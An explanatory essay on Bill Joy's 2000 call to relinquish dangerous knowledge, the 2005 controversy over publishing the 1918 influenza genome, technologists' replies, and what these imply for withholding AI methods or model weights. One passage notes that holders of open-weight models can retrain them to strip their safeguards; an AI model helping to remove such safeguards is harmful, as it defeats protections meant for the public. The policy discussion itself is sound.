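# Bill Joy's call to relinquish dangerous knowledge, and what it predicts about restricting the publication of dangerous AI research

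## What did Bill Joy propose in 2000?

In April 2000, the American computer scientist Bill Joy proposed that humanity keep certain technologies from being developed by choosing not to pursue the knowledge behind them. He called this relinquishment. Joy was then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, and he made the proposal in *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay in the magazine *Wired*. He had in mind genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, or GNR for short. By robotics he meant intelligent machines, so the essay is also an early argument about artificial intelligence (AI). AI companies and governments now face a practical version of this choice when they decide whether to publish a dangerous method or let strangers download a powerful system.

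### From Berkeley Unix to the essay

Joy had made his name by sharing knowledge. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he led work on a version of the operating system Unix which, according to the Computer History Museum, was the first with the internet's networking rules built in. He sent it out on tape with its source code, the human-readable text of the programs, so that others could study and improve it. He also wrote the text editor vi, and in 1982 he co-founded Sun, where he worked on the SPARC processor and the Java programming language. In a 2011 oral history for the Computer History Museum (2022), he still put the Berkeley tapes first among the turning points of his career, because they had let universities other than Carnegie, Stanford and MIT do real computer research. His warning therefore came from an insider, whereas earlier ones, the journalist John Markoff (2000) noted, had typically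 come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

Joy dated his unease to one conversation in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle during a technology conference when Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, joined them. Kurzweil recalled in *The 21st Century* (2001) that this was at Lake Tahoe. Kurzweil argued that technical progress was speeding up and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record and now heard a strong argument that such a future was close. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy came away sure that Kurzweil had understated the dangers.

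One passage in the book troubled him most. It described two possible futures. In one, people rely on machines until society becomes too complex for humans to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else. Readers learned only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but "saw some merit in the reasoning". He showed the passage to friends. Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose technical knowledge he respected above anyone else's, told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

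Joy's worry became more urgent in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy had expected Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, to hold only until about 2010, but now he expected it to hold for another thirty years. That October he gave a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which later printed it as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). In the talk, Joy already expressed his fear of powerful technologies in the hands of small groups, but he asked only for a discussion. He called for relinquishment in the *Wired* essay, an expanded version of the talk that he wrote with help from the magazine's editor.

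### The argument

The essay makes a fairly tight argument amid autobiography, science fiction and the history of the atomic bomb. The argument starts from self-replication. Joy wrote that a bomb goes off once, while a robot, an engineered organism or a molecular machine might copy itself, and then the harm no longer depends on how much the first person built. He put the point more simply to Casey Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, using the example of a flu virus, which spreads when someone sneezes and then multiplies in other people's bodies without needing a factory.

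In genetics, Joy feared a "white plague", a designed disease that kills selectively, named after a novel by Frank Herbert. In nanotechnology, he feared "gray goo", tough artificial replicators that could outcompete natural bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had won Joy over to nanotechnology in the 1980s, had imagined molecular machines called assemblers that could build almost any product, but he had also warned of this danger.

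Any case for secrecy rests on Joy's next premise, that GNR technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he named the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required nearly unobtainable raw materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale operations. Joy expected computing to bring about the change. He told Walker that genetics and nanotechnology were becoming fields in which people design on a screen, and that as this happened the barrier to entry would fall and finally disappear. In *Killjoy* (2000), an interview with the online magazine Salon that April, he predicted that if everyone had a personal computer a million times as powerful, "crazy people" would design new diseases and build them. If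 he was right, guarding materials and facilities would no longer protect anyone, and information would be the main thing left to guard.

Joy was less consistent about who he feared would cause harm. In the essay he wrote of "extreme individuals", and remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. He told Salon that commercial companies did not worry him. Yet he told Walker that he feared a film villain less than a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw. In his Computer History Museum interview, he said the essay had been about small numbers of people committing terrorism. The difference matters because keeping a finding secret may stop a terrorist who could not have worked it out alone, but does not prevent an accident in the laboratory that already has it.

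Commerce made the problem harder. Governments had developed most of the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction in their own laboratories, where they could keep results secret for a time. Corporations were developing GNR technologies, competing with one another for enormous sums, and Joy thought no one would profit from publicising the dangers.

A mistake would also be permanent. Uranium must be mined and refined, but anyone can copy an idea for free. "Once they are out, they are out," Joy wrote of ideas. He added that the last step to self-replication might be small, unlike the large and difficult test that ended the Manhattan Project, and could come as suddenly as the news of the first cloned mammal. A society that waited for proof of the danger might therefore wait too long.

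Joy rejected defence as an alternative to relinquishment. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would protect the biosphere from dangerous replicators, much as an immune system protects a body. Joy answered that immune systems sometimes attack the body they belong to, and that nothing could prevent the shield from doing the same to the biosphere. His more general objection, which he made most clearly in the interview with Walker, was that a defence has to be perfect because it must stop every virus, including those nobody has seen before. For robotics and genetic engineering, Joy does little more in the essay than assert that shields would come too late and would be at least as dangerous as what they guarded against.

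Joy also rejected escape into space, because most people would stay behind and the danger might follow those who left. That left relinquishment, which he defined as limiting development "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He argued by elimination but considered few options, which weakens his case. He gave ordinary government regulation, the middle course most readers would think of, one sentence in a footnote, saying he took no comfort in it.

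Joy considered the problem urgent because he expected these technologies within decades. He wrote that by 2030 industry was likely to be building machines in quantity that were a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. (In the October talk he had said 2029.) He expected human-level computing power in about 30 years and thought an intelligent robot possible by 2030. It would then be a small step, he thought, to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. He expected molecular electronics to mature and become enormously lucrative within the decade, and the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible to come "quite likely within the next 20 years", so by about 2020. The essay gives no date for an engineered plague, though he told Salon that within 20 or 30 years, and probably sooner, people would be able to manufacture whatever they could design. He relied on others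 for the odds of extinction. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving.

### How Joy meant to enforce it

Joy cited biological weapons as evidence that relinquishment was possible. The United States had stopped developing them, unilaterally and without preconditions. By Joy's account, it reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but little to duplicate, so an American programme would end up arming rogue states and terrorists. Governments then wrote the renunciation into the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Regardless of how those treaties have fared since, the same reasoning applies to any field in which discovery takes much more effort than imitation.

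Joy wanted verification for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), modeled on the biological weapons treaty but on an unprecedented scale. It would need to cover cyberspace as well as physical sites. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle on violations, even at high personal cost. Joy cited Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction.

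Joy acknowledged that relinquishment would be hard to verify. Inspectors can confirm that someone has given up an activity only if they can tell it from legitimate work, and he conceded that GNR technologies do not divide clearly into military and commercial uses, whereas nuclear technology more or less had. Companies would have to expose trade secrets and individuals would lose some privacy, and he expected strong resistance. He supposed that new forms of intellectual property protection would make this bearable, but did not say what they might be. He also admitted that people would first have to agree, "as a species", on what they wanted, and he foresaw an arms race if they did not. When Markoff interviewed him just before publication, Joy doubted that anyone could restrain these developments in the commercial world at all.

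In *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper profile from October 2000, Douglas Dixon found few practical measures in Joy's essay beyond the call for relinquishment. This slightly understates what Joy wrote about verification. But Joy never listed the experiments or lines of research that should stop, and inspectors would have needed such a list before they could begin.

### Not doing, not publishing, not releasing

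Joy's essay is about limiting the pursuit of knowledge, and he did not ask anyone to keep a result out of a journal. He came closest to discussing publication when he wrote that if open access to knowledge, together with its unlimited development, put everyone in danger of extinction, people would have to re-examine even that long-held value. He did not take the point further. The only decision to publish that he weighed was the newspapers' decision to print Kaczynski's manifesto, which he discussed in a footnote. Secrecy would even work against his enforcement plan, because verification needs transparency, and a scientist who hides a result from the public may well be hiding it from the inspectors too.

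This was normal for the time. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, a study of worries about the misuse of biology, Western policy discussions before the attacks of September 2001 focused on physical control of dangerous microbes and access to them, and included little about controlling information. Joy began to move towards controlling information within weeks of the essay. He told Salon that something had to be restricted, and listed "their actions, the information itself, the tools to do it" as possibilities.

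That list is close to a distinction that any discussion of restricting research needs to make. Relinquishment means not doing the research, so that nobody has the result. It can fail if one group somewhere carries on. Withholding means doing the research but keeping some or all of the result from the public. It can fail if the result leaks or a second group finds the same thing. A group can also publish what it found but keep back the artefact, meaning the thing the research produced, such as a live virus or a trained AI model. This can fail if someone steals the artefact or builds another from the published description.

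AI developers can withhold a model's weights, its training method, or both. A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. What it does depends on its weights, a list of often billions of numbers used in a fixed pattern of arithmetic. A computer, not a programmer, sets these numbers through training. It runs the model on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The training method includes the pattern of arithmetic, the choice and preparation of the examples, and many settings that engineers find by trial and error. The weights are the product of this method, and anyone who has the file can copy them at almost no cost.

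A developer can publish the method it used to make a model and keep the weights on its own machines, or put the weights on the internet without explaining how it made them. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* uses "open-weight" for models whose weights people can download and run on their own computers. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall the copies. A developer can also keep both the method and the weights private and sell access through a website, where users send in text and get text back.

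These choices come in degrees. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, observes that the more components of a model a developer releases, the easier it is for others to reproduce, modify and use the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which a developer's freedom to publish weights would depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular case.

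Who gains from a disclosure depends on whether it reveals a model's weights or the method behind it. Someone with the weights of a finished model can run it, and can retrain it to drop its safeguards, without paying for the original training. The method alone is of little use to that person, but it helps a company or state with the chips and data to train its own model, possibly a better one. Joy feared individuals above all, at least in the essay, so releasing weights is closer to what worried him than publishing a paper. A government that worries about rival states has at least as much reason to guard the method as the weights.

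## How did Joy come to ask for limits on publication?

Joy first called for limits on research, and about five years later for limits on publication. Most of his examples in those years were dangerous microbes. In May 2000, a month after the essay, he told an audience at Harvard that once computer code could be a weapon, the law would need a sharper line between weapons and speech. "We may have to amend the Constitution," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson. He already thought the law might have to control information, though constitutional amendments are rarely adopted.

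He then signed a contract for a book of what he called more gloomy thoughts, and moved into a New York hotel with a room full of books on plague and nuclear bombs. In his February 2006 talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy recalled being in the city on 11 September 2001. The book never appeared. He told *Wired* in Reiss's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003) that he had written two manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call that he said nobody needed any more. The second proposed remedies, and he was holding it back because they did not satisfy him.

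The remedies he did mention to Reiss were modest. He thought scientists had to police themselves and did not want the government to take charge. He still wanted an oath for scientists, and hoped for leadership from international bodies like Pugwash, which works on nuclear policy. But by now he was objecting to publication itself. He complained that scientists wanted to put the gene sequences of pathogens on the internet, and said that after one serious accident people would want to throw those scientists in jail. (A gene sequence is the order of the chemical units that carry an organism's hereditary instructions. Once someone has determined it, anyone can store and copy it like any other text.) When asked what would make scientists accept limits, he answered "Catastrophe."

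### Guilds and insurance

Joy was making more specific proposals by 2004, when Jon Gertner profiled him for the *New York Times Magazine*. He wanted science guilds, professional bodies that could limit access to dangerous ideas, and compulsory insurance for companies whose peers judged their research risky. "Perhaps some knowledge won't be made public," he told Gertner, in a passage reproduced in Heron's *Bill Joy in NYT*. Nobody would be able to get the code to the plague or the flu just by asking. As evidence of the danger, he pointed to a poliovirus researchers had assembled in a laboratory and to copies of the plague genome on the web. He put the chance of a "civilization changing event" at perhaps as high as 50 percent.

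A company that wanted a pathogen's genome would have to ask a guild, which could refuse. Insurance would discourage dangerous work through its price. An insurer has to charge at least the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do, so a laboratory with a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a trillion dollars of damage would owe at least a million dollars a year. The most dangerous projects would become too expensive to run, without any official forbidding them. Joy had told Reiss that market prices leave out catastrophes because nobody enters them in the accounts. Compulsory insurance would add their expected cost to a company's accounts. In the 2006 talk he went further and suggested that a company might sell a new drug without a regulator's approval if it could convince an actuary that the drug was safe.

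The insurance proposal is poorly suited to the disasters Joy cared about most. Actuaries work from records of past losses, and there are none for engineered pandemics. If their estimate of the probability is wrong by a factor of a hundred, so is the premium. No insurer could pay out a trillion dollars, and terrorists would not buy insurance. Insurance better suits ordinary business ventures that go wrong, while the guild is aimed at malicious outsiders, so together the two proposals cover both dangers Joy had wavered between in 2000. Insurance would affect publication only if the law also held authors liable for what strangers did with their papers. Joy may have wanted something like that, since he complained in the talk that scientists and engineers have no personal responsibility for the consequences of their actions.

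The guild had a different weakness, because it would restrict only what its members agreed was dangerous, and many scientists did not share Joy's fears. Gertner reported that some called him a neo-Luddite, and that others thought a programmer was unqualified to speak about biology. In 2005 a group of scientists much like a guild reviewed one of the most dangerous genetic sequences known and decided in favor of publication.

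### The 1918 influenza genome

The influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919 killed an estimated 50 million people. Scientists later spent about a decade piecing together the virus's genes from fragments in tissue that the US Army had preserved and in the body of an Inupiat woman buried in frozen ground for more than 75 years. In *Nature* on 6 October 2005, Jeffery Taubenberger of the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology and his colleagues reported that the virus had probably passed whole from birds to people. Scientific American's *Killer Resurrected* explained that milder pandemics had come from mixtures of human and bird strains. A paper in *Science* the next day described a live, reconstructed virus and its effects on mice. As a condition of publication, *Science* required the researchers to place the full genome in GenBank, a US government database that anyone can read online.

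The editors of *Science* had consulted the heads of three government bodies beforehand, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. All three thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. At the last minute, Michael Leavitt, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, insisted that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity examine the work as well. The government had set up this board of outside experts about a year earlier, after scientific societies pressed for a system in which researchers would regulate themselves with expert advice.

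The board unanimously endorsed publication. It asked only that the authors spell out the benefits to public health, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. Its approval may not have mattered much, because Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said he could and would have published anyway. He relied on a presidential directive that keeps research open unless the government has classified it. Paul Keim, a board member, later wished the group had had more time. He told Scientific American in *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that he had "some regrets about that decision" because of the effect it would have had on policy.

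This was close to the self-policing Joy had recommended to Reiss. Researchers, editors and a panel of experts all considered the danger before publication, but Joy thought their decision was badly wrong.

### The op-ed with Kurzweil

In 2000, Ray Kurzweil had argued against Joy that society should give up only narrow, specified areas of dangerous work, not whole fields. On 17 October 2005, the two published a joint article in the *New York Times*, *A recipe for destruction*. Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the decision to publish the genome "extremely foolish". They described the genome as essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction, and said that no responsible scientist would publish precise designs for an atomic bomb.

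They considered the genome more dangerous than a bomb design for two reasons. The first was Joy's earlier premise that such weapons need no rare materials, which they now applied to a single file. The second was the number of people a virus could kill. They wrote that an atomic bomb in a city might kill a million people, but a deadly and highly contagious virus could kill tens of millions, and some estimates were in the hundreds of millions.

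Joy later said he had read in a scientific journal that the 1918 virus was too dangerous to send by courier, so laboratories that wanted it should reconstruct it themselves. Public health authorities were guarding the virus closely, while anyone could download the information needed to make a copy. Earl Brown, a University of Ottawa flu researcher quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, said that with the sequence available he could recreate the virus in his own laboratory. But Brown was an expert with a laboratory, and the comparison with a bomb design leaves out how much skill the work demands. Kurzweil and Joy conceded that synthesis would be difficult, "but far from impossible".

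Their alternative had four parts:

- Scientists would publish specific insights, such as the finding that a certain mutation may partly explain why the virus was so deadly, without the complete sequence.
- Researchers who gave suitable security assurances could receive the precise genome.
- Scientific organisations would make international agreements to limit such publications, and would discuss with governments and industry who should be responsible for what.
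- Governments would pay for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against new viruses, whether natural or man-made.

The first two parts together are what people now usually call tiered access, where everyone may read the general finding but only vetted people get the hazardous details. The fourth part is a change for Joy, who had argued in 2000 that a defence must be perfect to be useful. He now wanted defence as well as restriction because, he said in the 2006 talk, no limitation would stop every "crazy person".

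Kurzweil had gone further on his own. In a statement on 9 October, which KurzweilAI published as *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005), he demanded that the government take the sequence down at once. He wanted access limited to scientists who had passed a security investigation and signed a secrecy agreement, with criminal penalties for disclosure. He also wanted Congress to ban such data from the government's public websites. The joint article included none of these legal measures and described removal as "a bit like trying to gather the horses back into the barn". Joy's preference for self-policing may explain why the article was milder, but neither man said so.

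So for a short time Kurzweil, the optimist, was asking for stricter controls than Joy, the pessimist. A single genome is such a narrow, specific danger that Kurzweil could do this without abandoning his earlier position, and Joy did not have to ask anyone to stop studying influenza. They disagreed about whole fields of research, but they quickly agreed about this one document, which they thought could be separated into a useful finding and a dangerous recipe. Their agreement came too late to affect the sequence, which had been public for more than a week. A narrow limit of this kind requires someone to spot the dangerous document before it is published, and the board had seen this one only at the last minute.

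### The case for publishing

Anthony Fauci and Julie Gerberding (2005), in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*, had defended publication on 5 October, before the papers came out. Fauci ran the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and Gerberding ran the CDC, two of the bodies that had advised *Science* to publish. Their main concern was H5N1, a bird flu that had infected at least 116 people in Asia since December 2003 and killed 60 of them, but did not yet pass easily from person to person. Scientists had compared H5N1 with the 1918 virus and found that it already had five of ten genetic changes associated with human transmission, so surveillance teams could watch for the rest. The research might also lead to new targets for drugs and vaccines.

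Kurzweil and Joy could accept all of this and still object to publishing the full sequence, because a list of warning signs is the kind of insight they wanted published. The best argument for publishing the sequence itself came from the advisory board, which wanted the scientific community to be able to validate the results and build on them. Other scientists cannot check a claim about a genome they are not allowed to see. Vetted access would partly solve this problem, but it would shut out any laboratory that lacked the right connections or was in the wrong country. Much depends on how many useful researchers vetting would exclude for each dangerous person it stopped, and neither side gave an estimate.

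Fauci and Gerberding also wrote that a worldwide ban on research into such viruses would be "impossible and counterproductive". That is an argument against relinquishing the research, but a much weaker one against withholding its results. They added that the techniques were not new and that anyone with the will and means could already use them. This is less reassuring than they intended, because if the techniques were already available, publishing the sequence supplied what was missing.

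Some critics thought the research itself was too dangerous. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, saw "a risk verging on inevitability" that the virus would escape or that someone would release it. Withholding the genome from publication could not have prevented an escape.

The 1918 influenza genome was probably easier to withhold than most findings, because rediscovering it would have required scarce tissue from victims and, judging by the original effort, years of work. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* (2012) argues that such knowledge is unlikely to be contained, because scientists discuss their work at conferences, in emails and over coffee. But an influenza genome is more than 13,000 chemical units long, so gossip can reveal that someone has the sequence, and perhaps how they got it, without revealing the sequence itself.

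### Joy's position in 2006

Joy had joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in about 2005. His partners there read the article and began looking at how prepared the world was for a pandemic. They found many gaps, and in early 2006 the firm raised $200 million to invest in antiviral drugs, rapid tests, surveillance and vaccines. This gave Joy a financial interest in biodefence, although he had begun giving his warnings several years before the fund existed.

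Joy did not think the money would solve the problem. "We have to limit access to certain information," he said in the 2006 talk, adding that we must accept this to have a civilisation. He knew that scientists would resist, because they still remembered what the Church had done to Galileo. That June, he told *New Scientist* that scientists were still publishing pathogen sequences, which he called "really quite dangerous" (Huang, *How much do we need to know?*, 2006). He thought society could greatly reduce the risk without losing much of its ability to innovate.

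His fears had narrowed along with his remedy. In 2000 he had warned of extinction, and of robots and nanomachines as well as germs. He now told Huang that he did not believe humanity would die out this century, though it "could make a pretty big mess". His firm was also putting $100 million into environmental technology, including new materials such as carbon nanotubes, which he praised warmly. (Nanotubes do not copy themselves, so this did not contradict the essay.)

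### The sequence since 2005

No known attack or outbreak has been traced to the published genome. This is only limited evidence for openness, because so few people have ever tried to start a pandemic that twenty years without an attack would be likely even if the sequence had made one considerably easier. A more direct reason for calm, given in *The Fear of the Known*, is that the 1918 strain would probably no longer cause a pandemic. Most people have been exposed to related strains, hundreds of millions receive flu vaccine each year, and antibiotics now treat the secondary infections that killed many people in 1918. If that is right, Kurzweil and Joy's comparison with an atomic bomb greatly overstated the likely deaths, at least from the original virus.

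Opinion has stayed divided. Peter Palese, a virologist who had worked on the reconstruction, drew on that experience in a later dispute over H5N1 research. In *Don't censor life-saving science*, Palese (2012) rejected control over who may see such information, including vetted access as well as secrecy. *Back to the future in a petri dish*, a 2017 review of resurrected microbes, still counts the publication of such genomes among the risks of studying ancient pathogens. Kurzweil reprinted *A recipe for destruction* in December 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and wrote that the issue was just as important as it had been fifteen years earlier.

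## What did other technologists reply?

Most of the technologists who answered Joy at length thought relinquishment would fail, and several thought it would increase the danger. Ordinary readers were more sympathetic. In July 2000 *Wired* printed letters from 85 people, and *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a post to a mailing list whose members had already harshly criticized the essay, laments that most of them were favourable. But many of the letters in Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000) thank Joy for raising the alarm, which doesn't mean their writers thought relinquishment would work.

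Few critics denied the danger altogether. Virginia Postrel, editor-at-large of *Reason* magazine, called Joy's essay childish, but in the magazine's *Joy, to the World* (2000) she agreed that the technologies could be "genuinely scary". The critics' doubts were mostly about intelligent machines. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued in *Ethical robots* (2008) that Joy's case about AI and robotics fails, and that people should fear what some humans may do with robots, which is close to Joy's own fear of extreme individuals.

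Joy had asked people to stop certain research, so nearly all the replies defend research. Only the physicist Freeman Dyson and the game writer Sheldon Pacotti said much about censorship or publication, both in 2003. An argument against closing a field may be weak against keeping one recipe out of a journal, so we also need to ask whether each reply works against withholding.

### Who would stop, and who would not

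Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits, replied in May 2000 with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He argued that six billion people would never reach the agreement Joy's plan needed, because they would not give up technologies that promised them health, wealth and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so he saw no way to stop every company, government and hidden group from doing work that is much harder to detect.

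Max More thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because the people who stopped would be the responsible ones, leaving powerful abilities with "those full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to develop technology faster, so that they would have defences ready against other people's attacks and accidents.

Max More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little and may bring an infinite reward. Suppose relinquishment lowers the probability of catastrophe by *d*, the catastrophe would cause a loss *L*, and giving up the technology forfeits benefits worth *C*. Relinquishment is then worthwhile if *d* × *L* is greater than *C*. When *L* is human extinction, even a tiny *d* seems to be enough. But More thought *C* was enormous, because billions of people suffer from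 diseases and shortages that the technologies might end. He also put the chance of a worldwide ban at practically zero and believed a partial ban would raise the risk, which would make *d* negative, so a larger *L* would count against relinquishment.

The dispute is therefore about whether *d* is positive or negative. More assumed, with little argument, that advanced knowledge protects the people who have it. Joy believed the opposite, because a defender has to stop every attack, while an attacker has to succeed only once. If Joy was right, a careful laboratory that races ahead gains little protection and becomes one more place from which something dangerous can escape.

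Even if More was right about defence, his argument supports doing the research but not publishing it. He wrote that open societies could hope to defend themselves only by "possessing the most advanced technological knowledge". Publishing that knowledge would give it to the people he feared. A government that took his advice might sensibly do the research and keep the results secret. Withholding results also sacrifices much less than giving up a field, so a much smaller *d* would justify it.

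Postrel objected that nobody could enforce a ban. Joy had said that the new weapons would need no large facilities, and she pointed out that inspectors would then have to watch "every garage, every basement, every bathroom" on the planet. This is a good argument because it uses Joy's own premise against his remedy. Gregory Stock, who ran a programme on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in a letter to *Wired* that only an intrusive totalitarian system covering the whole world could seriously delay these technologies.

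John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, applied the same objection to AI ten years later. As McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, explained, a nuclear bomb needs substantial infrastructure and only a few technologies, while many routes lead to AI and researchers were likely to discover more. He wrote that AI research "can be done in a garage". He also went through the oath that Joy wanted scientists to take, and found four reasons why it would fail:

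- Many scientists would refuse it because they did not share Joy's forecasts.
- Governments would not let their scientists keep it, because computing matters too much to defence.
- Private industry would pay people well to break it.
- Scientists who wanted to keep it could not tell which discoveries would turn out to push AI forward.

McGinnis concluded that the United States should speed up the development of safe AI instead. He wanted expert panels to award grants for "friendly AI", much as the National Institutes of Health does for medical research. By this he meant AI that would not decide on its own to harm people. If friendly AI stayed ahead in computing power, it could help guard against more dangerous kinds. This plan has the same difficulty as More's, because a programme that published its methods would give away its lead.

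Companies now train the most capable AI models in data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a garage. McGinnis allowed for such a change by limiting part of his claim to "current levels of technology". His point still holds for small models, and for anyone who downloads a large open-weight model and alters it at home.

Limits on publication are easier to enforce than limits on research that someone could do in a basement, because anyone can see whether a paper has appeared. But it is still hard to check whether a group has a result it hasn't published, and a government worried about rivals would care a great deal about that.

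Dyson offered some evidence against More's claim that partial restraint is worse than none. In The New York Review of Books in February 2003, he acknowledged that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention extensively until 1991. More expected this kind of cheating, but Dyson still thought the world "far better off" with the treaty, because without it nobody would have legal grounds to complain about a biological weapons programme or act against one. The Americans had given up their own programme three years before the treaty, partly for fear of arming terrorists and partly, Dyson added, because they could hardly imagine wanting to use the weapons. He thought that in this case, at least, the United States was safer for having disarmed, even though the Soviet Union cheated.

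### Whole fields or narrow limits

Kurzweil was the critic who agreed most with Joy. He had helped cause Joy's alarm, and he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected only to the breadth of Joy's remedy. Kaczynski had wanted to give up all modern technology, and Kurzweil read Joy as wanting to give up whole fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil proposed what he called fine-grained relinquishment, in which scientists give up narrow, specified things and continue with the rest.

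Kurzweil gave two main reasons for leaving the fields open. The first was that their benefits and dangers are entangled. Engineers in many industries have been making things smaller for decades, each for their own purposes, and that work leads to nanotechnology, so there is no single project to cancel. Medicine likewise depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computing. Kurzweil made this point by quoting an unnamed "observer" at length and then revealing that it was Kaczynski, a device he had already used in his book. He agreed with Kaczynski that nobody could keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, but disagreed about which outweighed the other.

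His other reason was that a broad ban would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise". This assumes that outlaws can do advanced research without the journals, suppliers and trained colleagues that legal scientists have. The Soviet Union did, but it was a superpower with its own institutes. A terrorist group depends much more on what others have discovered and published, so it would have less to use if legal research stopped. The argument is more convincing for knowledge that already exists than for discoveries nobody has made.

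Kurzweil took his examples of fine-grained relinquishment from nanotechnology. One was a proposed ethical guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also wanted a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. In the broadcast architecture, designed by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine has to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, so whoever runs the server can stop the copying. Kurzweil thought this scheme impossible in biology because living cells carry their instructions with them as DNA. An AI company that keeps a model's weights on its own machines can similarly cut off its users, but it loses that power once the weights are public.

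He did not expect narrow limits to be enough by themselves, so he also wanted regulators to oversee the work, engineers to develop defences specific to each technology, and the police to use computers for surveillance. He accepted more control than readers who remember him as the optimist in this debate may realise.

Kurzweil's test case was the computer virus, an artificial thing that copies itself. When viruses first appeared, people feared they would destroy the networks they infected. By 2000, he wrote, a largely effective "immune system" had developed, and the damage was much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people got from computers and networks. He did not explain how he arrived at this figure. Computer viruses do not kill anyone, but Kurzweil thought this strengthened his case. People release them more freely because they are not deadly, and society is fairly relaxed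 about them but would respond far more intensely to something lethal.

That answer is clever but incomplete. A programmer can distribute a repair as fast as a computer virus spreads, and the owner of an infected computer can wipe it and start again, but a new vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, and doctors can't bring back patients who have died. Defenders of computers have also learned from many attacks that did limited harm, whereas Joy feared a first disaster too big to learn from. A low average loss does little to address that fear. The record of computer viruses is good evidence about attacks on software, including any that AI makes easier, but weak evidence about plagues.

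The entanglement of benefits and dangers is a good reason to keep a field open, but not to publish everything in it. A vaccine researcher needs to know a lot of virology, but may not need the complete sequence of one lethal strain. Kurzweil evidently agreed, since in 2005 he asked the government to take down the 1918 influenza genome. Benefits and dangers can also be entangled in a single document, if a vaccine designer needs the same sequence an attacker wants. But someone has to show this for the particular document, and can't do so just by pointing out that medicine in general depends on chemistry.

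### Judging in advance

Narrow limits require somebody to identify the dangerous item beforehand. Michael Dertouzos, the head of MIT's computer science laboratory, thought nobody could do this. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he gave examples from his own field. In 1963 engineers built computers that many people could use at once, to spread the cost of a $2 million processor. In 1970 the US Defense Department's research agency pioneered the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying expensive computers for its contractors. Both projects succeeded because they let people share information, which wasn't their original purpose. He also cited radar, which began as a weapon of war and became a basis of air travel.

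Dertouzos added that people cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars or nuclear power have been good for society, "yet Joy wants us to make these judgments prospectively". According to *Weapons and Hope* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), Dyson similarly thought that nobody could predict early in a major scientific development how large its risks or benefits would be, and that people should deal with dangers as they emerged.

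The examples show that inventors often fail to foresee how people will use a technology decades later. They are weaker evidence about whether an expert can recognise an immediate hazard. The scientists who reconstructed the 1918 virus knew that it had killed tens of millions of people without having to predict the future of virology. A decision about publication also comes later than a decision about research, when there is a result to examine. Dertouzos's argument is therefore stronger against relinquishment than against withholding. It keeps some force against withholding because an editor who holds back a paper may see the harm it could do without knowing which useful discoveries it would have led to.

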